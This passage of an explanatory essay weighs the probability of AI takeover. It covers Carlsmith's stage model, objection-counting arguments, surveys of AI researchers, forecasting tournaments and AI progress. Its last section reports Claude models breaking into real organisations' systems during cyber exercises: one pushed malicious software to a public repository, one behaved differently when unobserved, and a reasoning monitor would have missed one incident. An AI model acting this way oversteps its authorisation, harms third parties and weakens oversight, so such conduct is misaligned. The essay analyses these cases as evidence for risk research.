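| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
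| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth row is close to an estimate of the probability of AI takeover. The last step adds a judgement about value, because someone might think a future run by AI systems would be good.

Carlsmith called the result "highly-unstable". When he put in low and high values for the steps, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Fairly small changes can double it. For example, if the first five probabilities were 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, it would be 10.4%. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy humanity's entire future. That probability has no 2070 deadline and covers more than power-seeking systems, so his estimate may not have risen further.

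Readers judged the original 5% against the probability they had started with. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented the estimate, objected that 5% meant being 95% confident there would be no such disaster, which seemed far too confident. To someone starting from the record of past inventions, 5% would seem alarmingly high. Carlsmith partly shared this second reaction. His scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong.

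One can also estimate the probability by listing the ways humanity could survive. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if four protections all fail. AI might hit a technical limit, people might ban the research, the systems might have harmless goals, or people might detect and disable harmful systems. If each protection has a 50% chance of working once the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

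Grossi replies that 50% is too generous for the last protection. The best tools for watching powerful AI systems will probably be other AI systems, which are useless if nobody can make them trustworthy. If half of the ways of detecting harmful systems depend on trustworthy AI, the last protection has only a 25% chance of working after the third has failed, and the total rises to 9.4%. Protections can also interfere with each other. A ban that eventually failed might leave people with outdated methods for controlling systems built despite it.

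There are also protections nobody has thought of. Adding one with a 50% chance of working halves the original 6.25%, and adding four lowers it to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for a particular figure, because nobody knows how many of these protections to add.

### Ten weak objections

Richard Hanania, Pinker's correspondent, had always found the arguments for AI doom somewhat compelling and yet felt sure that they were wrong. Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, explains why. The pessimists have to be right about everything, while a sceptic needs only one good objection. Suppose there are ten objections, each with only a 20% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are wrong is

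0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

so the pessimists have about an 11% chance of being right, even though every objection is weak.

He then lists eight objections of his own, with probabilities that he says he made up. They include the possibilities that AI research will stagnate indefinitely (35%), that alignment will turn out to be fairly trivial (30%) and that AI will simply be benevolent (10%). Together the eight objections leave a 12% chance of doom. He multiplies this by the chance that people could do something about it and gets 4%, which is the chance of a doom that people could do something about rather than the chance of doom overall.

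The calculation requires the objections to be independent, and Hanania admits that his overlap. He thinks the objection that AI systems will seek power only if someone programs them to may be part of the objection that alignment is easy. He also sees little difference between the objection that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and the objection that people misunderstand what intelligence is. If we count each pair as one objection and keep the higher of its two probabilities, his 12% becomes 22%.

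Each objection must also rule out a catastrophe if it is right. Indefinite stagnation might do that. He also objects that AI systems will keep one another in check, but concedes that this could create dangers as well as opportunities. If right, an objection like that might only halve the risk. The next table shows how much these assumptions matter for ten objections that each have a 20% chance of being right.

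| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Independent, and each is fatal | 11% |
| Five pairs, with both members of a pair right or both wrong; each is fatal | 33% |
| Independent, but each only halves the risk | 35% |
| All ten are right or all ten are wrong; each is fatal | 80% |

Every row also assumes that catastrophe is certain if all the objections fail, so Hanania's calculation starts at 100% and works down. Carlsmith's calculation treats any future that doesn't pass through his six steps as safe, though he suggested adding a percentage point or two for those futures. A sceptic who thinks takeover is unlikely even without a good objection to it would get a much lower answer than Hanania's from the same list of objections.

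One of Hanania's readers reversed his argument, saying that AI could kill everyone in many ways, each with some probability, and only one has to happen. With ten independent ways at 20% each, the chance of doom is 89%. This arithmetic is as sound as Hanania's, and both results depend on how each person chose to write the list.

A takeover probably requires all of Carlsmith's steps, but there may be many ways to complete one of them. For example, if a hundred companies each used a system with an independent 2% chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one system did so would be 87%.

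### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance and put the chance of passing all six at 2%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this to illustrate how someone can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Trump had passed four of the stages by the time Yudkowsky wrote. At 50% each, the remaining two would have given Trump a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

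Yudkowsky thinks people who estimate a probability by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages make three mistakes. They don't fully imagine how different the world would have to be for the earlier stages to have happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. And they avoid assigning probabilities near 100%, so every extra stage lowers the final estimate.

A made-up example shows how large an error the first mistake can cause. A woman thinks the people in charge of AI are equally likely to be careful or careless. Each of five safeguards has a 20% chance of failing if they are careful and an 80% chance if they are careless. Each safeguard therefore has a 50% chance of failing on average, and multiplying these chances gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%, as the probability that all five fail. But if the people are careless, that probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the true total is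 about 16%. After seeing four safeguards fail, she could be almost sure that the people were careless and should expect the fifth to fail too.

Carlsmith knew about these problems when he wrote his report. He tried a version with three steps instead of six, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps. He also noted that merging steps can hide how many things have to happen.

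Superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions, later estimated the same six steps. According to Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, multiplying their median answers gives a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, but their median answer for the whole sequence was 1%, five times as high. Yudkowsky would expect a gap in that direction, but it doesn't prove him right, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products even if every forecaster multiplies correctly.

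The multiplication rule is a theorem, so any fault lies in the numbers or in the list of stages. Yudkowsky chose the Trump example after the forecast had gone wrong, and one failure doesn't show that the method usually gives answers that are too low. He also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people to revive them later) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already assumed the earlier stages had gone well, and that he wanted to see more examples before calling the method a fallacy. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that long lists of ways for something to happen can be just as misleading, because they can push its probability too high.

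Sempere thinks people who worry about AI have been too quick to dismiss Carlsmith's method. A low product might mean that the method is biased, but it might also mean that catastrophe really does require many steps. An AI system that causes a large disaster would still have to do more to cause extinction. He suggests dividing one's credence between the two explanations. A reader who gets 5% by multiplying and 30% by estimating the whole thing directly, and who finds the explanations equally plausible, would estimate 17.5%. Sempere leans towards thinking that catastrophe does require many steps.

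Following his advice is better than discarding either figure. But her 30% also needs a source, and it may just be the probability she started with.

### Narrowing the gap

Some of the disagreement would disappear if people estimated the probability of the same event, by the same deadline and under the same conditions. Carlsmith's 5.1% allows for a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the systems by 2070. Someone who became sure that they could be built by then, but kept his estimates for the later steps, would divide by 0.65 and get 7.9%. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, and *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that the two groups disagreed less about longer time spans, so part of their dispute was about timing.

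The same project asked which discoveries would change people's minds. The worried group cared most about the results of alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power harmfully. Answering one group's questions would often not have changed the other group's views. Near-term economic effects, though much debated, mattered little to either group.

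The choice of reference class can also be tested, because the classes imply different trends well before any takeover. If AI is like other technologies, serious failures should become rarer as companies learn from them, as crashes did in aviation. If it is more like a rival species, systems should become harder to correct as they become more capable. But an AI that was hiding its aims could pass this test by appearing easy to correct.

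Suppose two people agree that the probability of takeover is 1% if AI is like other technologies and 30% if it is like a rival. One thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival comparison is right, and the other thinks there is an 80% chance. They then make four independent observations, each three times as likely under one comparison as under the other.

| | Starts with 20% on "rival" | Starts with 80% on "rival" |
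|---|---|---|
| Before the observations | 6.8% | 24% |
| All four favour "technology" | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| All four favour "rival" | 29% | 30% |

People who start from different comparisons end up with similar probabilities whichever way the evidence points, provided they agree beforehand on what each comparison predicts. If they interpret the observations only afterwards, each can find a reading that fits the comparison they already preferred.

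## What surveys and forecasting tournaments show

The people whose estimates of the probability of AI takeover reach the newspapers tend to hold striking views. Since 2016, researchers have also surveyed thousands of less famous AI specialists, and the Forecasting Research Institute has had specialists and superforecasters argue with each other for months.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's project, AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. It published the 2024 results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the answers predate the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. More than half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe humanity out or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, Alexander reports, and 72% thought safety research needed a higher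 priority.

The question includes extinction without takeover, so a researcher could answer 10% and still give AI takeover much less.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues for AI research. It offered payment, and 15% took part. Most respondents were more uncertain than pessimistic. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

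In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who saw the plainest version of the extinction question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. If the lower half of the answers averaged 2%, for example, the upper half must have averaged about 30%.

### How wording moves the answers

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents three versions of this question. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. The third version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems, and its median was 10%.

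Respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI by any means. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the three groups were random samples of the same respondents. Perhaps the third version made extinction easier to believe by describing how it would happen.

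The jump from 5% to 10% also looks larger than it is. Hardly anyone answers 7%, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Alexander doesn't mention which wording produced the "over half" in 2024. That figure is at least a dozen points above the lowest one from 2023 but may be no higher than the highest.

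The format of the answer may matter even more. A respondent who wants to express "unlikely, but not absurd" might write 5% without having considered whether she means 5% or 0.01%. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for odds of the form "one in so many", and listed the odds of some rare events for comparison, the median answer on human extinction fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million. The rare events may have pulled the answers down, and AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat the difference between 5% and 0.5% in such surveys as a careful measurement.

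Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answers as very different from the usual story of scientists fixated on extinction. The answers are compatible with the results of surveys that do ask for probabilities, because a researcher can worry most about another risk and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction.

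Other surveys use "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed over a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. In late 2025, the 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carry on as usual. Even with practical precautions, they put five above 10%, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralization of power. Because the threshold is so low, these figures can't be compared with estimates of the probability of extinction or takeover.

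Researchers' policy preferences are no easier to convert into probabilities. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In an earlier survey, covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured pushing ahead. Researchers may have become more cautious between the two surveys, but the questions differ, and someone can oppose full speed without wanting to slow down. A researcher who puts the probability of takeover at 1% might favour a slowdown because the stakes are so high, while one who puts it at 30% might oppose a slowdown because she expects less careful developers to carry on.

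### Who answers

If 85% of the people invited to a survey don't reply, those who do may not be representative. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some asked respondents to assume that machines would outperform people at everything. The second complaint is fair for the questions that include that assumption, but the plain extinction question doesn't include it.

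If many sceptics declined as he did, the results exaggerate researchers' concern. Paul Christiano asked how large the effect might be in a comment on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. He took the roughly 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and imagined that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others. In that case, the share among all the researchers invited would be

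(0.4 / 3) / (0.4 / 3 + 0.6) ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, an overall response rate of 15% would mean that about 33% of them replied, compared with 11% of the others. That seems a large difference for an invitation that described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". But even if the bias were that strong, nearly one researcher in five would give a probability of at least 10%.

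AI Impacts has evidence that the bias was smaller. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit because of the questions about extinction. Women were less likely than men to take part and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to take part, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their underrepresentation would have made researchers look less worried than they were.

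The most useful check is the median among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which was also 5%. These people had no strong reason to seek out a survey on the subject, so activists can't account for the overall median. But the result is a little disappointing for readers who want to learn from the researchers' judgement, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same median as everyone else, and their 5% may be closer to a first impression than to a conclusion.

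Self-selection is much stronger when the topic is advertised. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard that answered a version of AI Impacts' plain question before hearing any speakers. The audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The organizers think self-selection was probably part of the reason for the higher mean, but they had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

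### Do the sceptics know less?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning, about 10% of the 1,090 he had emailed. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

Respondents' answers formed two clusters. People in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off systems that behave badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second cluster saw AI as an agent that might be uncontrollable, and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Each cluster is a set of correlated opinions, so many respondents presumably held some from both.

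Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. That is a reasonable position, because someone can think a 20% chance of catastrophe is an absurd estimate and still want engineers to worry about a 1% chance.

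Field's most quoted finding is that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power, or knew only its name. Field's abstract gives a conflicting figure, that only 21% had heard of it. On either figure, many of the AI experts surveyed didn't know an idea that the usual case for AI takeover depends on.

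Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. If people become concerned when they learn the arguments, then much expert scepticism comes only from unfamiliarity, and a reader should discount it. Many of the estimates in the 2023 survey were first impressions, and on this reading they would rise if the respondents studied the subject.

The causation could also run the other way, through the self-selection that Sempere's fellow forecaster described. If mainly the people who already find AI takeover plausible read about it, the two groups will differ in familiarity even if no argument has changed anyone's mind. Field's sample makes this more likely to matter, because most of his safety researchers came from a fellowship in AI safety, which people who think the subject is a waste of time are unlikely to join. The safety researchers gave the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated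 an average of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning methods than the others. A sceptic would be making the same hasty inference in the opposite direction if she concluded from this that people worry because they don't understand how the systems work.

The unpersuaded reader has studied the basic case and rejected it, so neither pattern describes her well. She should give more weight to people who know the arguments well and still disagree than to experts who have never heard of instrumental convergence.

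### Which premises divide people

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them, and had two people check the results for thirty speakers. They sorted the premises into facts about the present, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values.

Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When the researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones by different speakers, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. For conclusions about AI and jobs, the share was only 37%, since a person can expect AI to destroy some jobs and create others.

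The speakers rarely disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates are almost as far apart as possible, agree on the current state of AI and both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people can recover from mistakes. LeCun expects people to develop AI gradually and find countermeasures as problems appear. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks people might not get the chance to recover from even a single failure.

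Across the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average against 5.47. The difference is so small that it gives little support to Pinker's complaint that worried people rely on long chains of dubious steps. If each premise had an independent 90% chance of being true and a conclusion needed all of its premises, the pessimists' conclusions would hold 54% of the time and the optimists' 56%.

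Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones. Still, evidence can in principle settle disputes over forecasts and causes. Koçak and colleagues suggest that finding the disputed premises may help onlookers more than the people arguing, and the Forecasting Research Institute has found that the people arguing are hard to help.

### The 2022 tournament

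In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts along the way, and the Institute offered money for explanations that persuaded others.

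The organizers could not use a prize paid in 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about extinction, so for the long-term questions they also rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

After months of debate, few participants had changed their minds much. The median superforecaster gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 0.38%, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

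If each group had thought the other equally likely to be right, both should have ended up near the same figure, about 1.1% by the geometric mean of the odds. Evidently they didn't think so. The superforecasters had reason to trust their own records, and the AI experts their knowledge of AI. Many of the experts came from circles that already worried about existential risk, so we can't tell from the tournament what a typical AI specialist would conclude after the same debate.

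It does provide some evidence on Field's correlation. The superforecasters spent months with the arguments for AI catastrophe and with people who believed them, and their median estimate stayed well under 1%. So unfamiliarity can't fully explain scepticism, though these superforecasters may be harder to persuade than most people.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The Institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group, in the project that looked for discoveries that would change people's minds. It chose eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and had them read and argue for eight weeks. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's odds fell from about 330 times the sceptics' odds to about 210 times.

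The best single test that the participants could find for the years before 2030 was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' estimates imply that learning the answer would remove, on average, only about 5% of their disagreement.

Both groups expected AI to surpass people at essentially all cognitive tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group. Their forecasts of harm were much closer when the Institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, which included extinction and severe declines in population or well-being. The sceptics gave these outcomes a probability of 30%, and the worried group gave them 40%. The sceptics seem to have expected a long delay between the arrival of such systems and the worst harm they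 might do, which would give people time to respond.

### Scoring the forecasts

By 2025 the Institute could score many of the tournament's short-term questions. One was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard.

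Both the superforecasters and the experts badly underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters more so. On four questions about AI's test results, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. Across all the scored questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The Institute also found that forecasters who did well on the short-term questions were neither clearly more nor clearly less worried about existential risk than those who did poorly. A reader therefore can't use the accuracy scores to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

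A difference might appear with more questions. There were few AI questions, and anyone who underestimated AI in general would have got most of them wrong, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. But skill at predicting test results may have little to do with skill at predicting whether people will keep control of AI.

The Olympiad question by itself favours the experts, with a likelihood ratio of 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7. A reader who began by thinking each group equally likely to have the right picture of AI would now give the experts a weight of about 79%. Her probability of extinction from AI by 2100, averaged across the two groups, would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%. A large error on one question makes little difference because the more accurate group's long-term figure was also low. She would also have to allow for having picked the question because the error was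 so large.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public about AI's future abilities, adoption and effects (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Because many of the forecasts come due within a few years, LEAP should eventually provide a much longer record than the tournament did.

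One early LEAP result shows how easily readers can misunderstand such forecasts. The Institute at first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. The question had actually asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The Institute corrected its report after a reader called titotal and others objected, according to an update to the forum post *Introducing LEAP*.

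These can be very different. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 5% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people will judge the same events differently. Her answer should be

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235, or 23.5%,

which is nearly five times the probability she gives to the scenario itself.

### What an unpersuaded person can infer

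The main results come from different questions, so the last column of the table isn't a single scale.

| Group | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
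| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Selected sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Selected worriers, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |

A reader who has rejected the basic case can't use these figures to refute anyone who says 0.5% or 10%, since well-informed people hold both views. The figures do show that some people who work on AI take extinction seriously, and AI Impacts considers showing this one of the main reasons for running its surveys. If the reader's low estimate depended partly on believing that nobody in the field did, she should raise her estimate.

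The 1,580 researchers' answers aren't 1,580 separate pieces of evidence, because many of the researchers had probably seen the same news and heard the same arguments. If the 2024 respondents resembled those of 2023, many had also given the subject little thought. Their answers are better evidence that people who know the technology don't find the danger absurd than that its probability is 5% rather than 1%.

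The superforecasters' low figures are harder for a worried person to dismiss because the superforecasters heard the case for worrying at length. But they also underestimated AI, and how much that error undermines their 0.38% depends on why the figure was low.

The sceptics in the 2023 project had already put the arrival of superhuman AI this century at 90%. If rapid progress raised that to 100%, a typical sceptic's estimate of the probability of extinction would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%, if nothing else in her view changed. Progress would matter much more to any superforecasters whose estimates were low because they doubted that such systems would arrive. Someone who gave their arrival a 10% chance, and now thinks it almost certain, should multiply her estimate by nearly ten.

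The sceptics' 30% for the next thousand years may mean that they expect a long delay between very capable AI and its worst effects. If so, faster progress could bring some of that risk into this century and leave people less time to respond. A high score in a mathematics contest would be weak evidence of this. It would be much stronger evidence if companies and governments handed important decisions to AI systems decades earlier than the sceptics expected.

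## What observed AI progress and behaviour add

Someone who rejects every written argument for AI takeover can still learn from what AI systems do. How much an observation should change her probability of takeover depends on how much more she would have expected it if one were coming than if it weren't.

Suppose she puts the probability of takeover at 6%, like the earlier reader who looked for a persuasive argument and found none. She then learns that an AI system disobeyed its instructions in order to finish a task. She thinks there was an 80% chance of this if takeover is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't, since a badly trained system could do it without being a danger to humanity. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6, so her odds go from 6:94 to 9.6:94, a probability of about 9%.

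If she thinks it was 80% likely either way, she should stay at 6%, however unpleasant the news is. The table shows other cases.

| Chance of the observation if takeover is coming | Chance if it isn't | Her probability if she sees it | Her probability if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 75% | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 6% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 3.8% | 13.8% |

### How fast AI is improving

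Staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

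Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main measurement, which uses an index combining the results of many tests. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

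Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that the latest leap in its models' abilities came from self-improvement, according to Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng*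 (2026). The measured index is better evidence than an executive's remark about his own products, though a lot may have changed in those few weeks. DeepMind may be getting less help from AI than Anthropic is, which would fit METR's lower figure for the whole industry.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, shortened its forecasts on 10 November. It now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down, a view that Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes as the group's consensus. According to the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), even the member who expected such AI soonest had previously given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The main evidence for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Updating on both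 this forecast and METR's finding would therefore count much of the same evidence twice.

Williams notes that the length of the software tasks that AI systems complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. At the slower rate, the tasks get about three times as long each year, and at the faster rate about eleven times. But Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that when the research group Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks based on its own staff's work, it concluded that AI could not yet automate them. They also report that the best models had gone in six months from struggling with a difficult strategy game to winning over 90% of their games at its basic level. AI seems to be improving fastest where success is easy to judge.

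### What faster progress leaves open

All this bears mainly on the basic case's condition that somebody builds superhuman AI. It also bears on the third premise, because a cycle in which AI builds better AI could give AI systems the power to take over. The first premise, about goal-directedness, gets some support too. Cotra points out that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and developers have since done all three. But the speed of progress provides almost no support for the second premise, that the systems will have bad goals.

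If a reader thinks AI takeover by 2040 is 5% likely given that superhuman AI arrives by then, evidence only about whether it will arrive by then cannot raise her overall estimate of takeover by 2040 above 5%. Faster progress could also raise the 5% itself, by leaving people less time to find and correct faults, but she would have to judge that separately.

METR also distinguishes a system's abilities from the danger it poses. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

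### Models that broke into real systems

Behaviour provides more evidence about the second premise. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise gave a model a fictional target and a secret to find. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

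In July Anthropic described the first three incidents it found as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. By September it thought this had been too generous, and it identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

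In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped when it recognized that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in reruns with clues that the attack was unauthorized.

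In these incidents, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between AI systems and no goal beyond the assigned task. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, though most of them probably gave a model little opportunity to do anything similar. The assessment leaves out a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in that case after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

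People who fear takeover have good reason to be alarmed by this. The models worked for hours towards a goal and explained away signs that they were hurting someone. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as unreal. Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

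Sceptics can reply that the models were doing what people had asked, in hacking exercises, without their usual safeguards. None of the models tried to gain power for itself. The newer models also behave better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. Anthropic is assessing its own products, but it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

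These incidents support the first premise more than the second, because they show persistence without showing a desire for control. They also provide only limited support for Christiano's worry about training agents to maximize reward. Anthropic found biased reasoning during training, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests training wasn't directly rewarding it.

The finding of no concealment should lower a reader's probability somewhat. Suppose she thinks it 70% likely if takeover is coming and 90% likely if it isn't. The gap is small because a system that was waiting for a better opportunity might have had nothing to hide in these exercises. If she gives the recklessness a ratio of 1.6, as before, and treats the two findings as independent given whether takeover is coming, the combined ratio is

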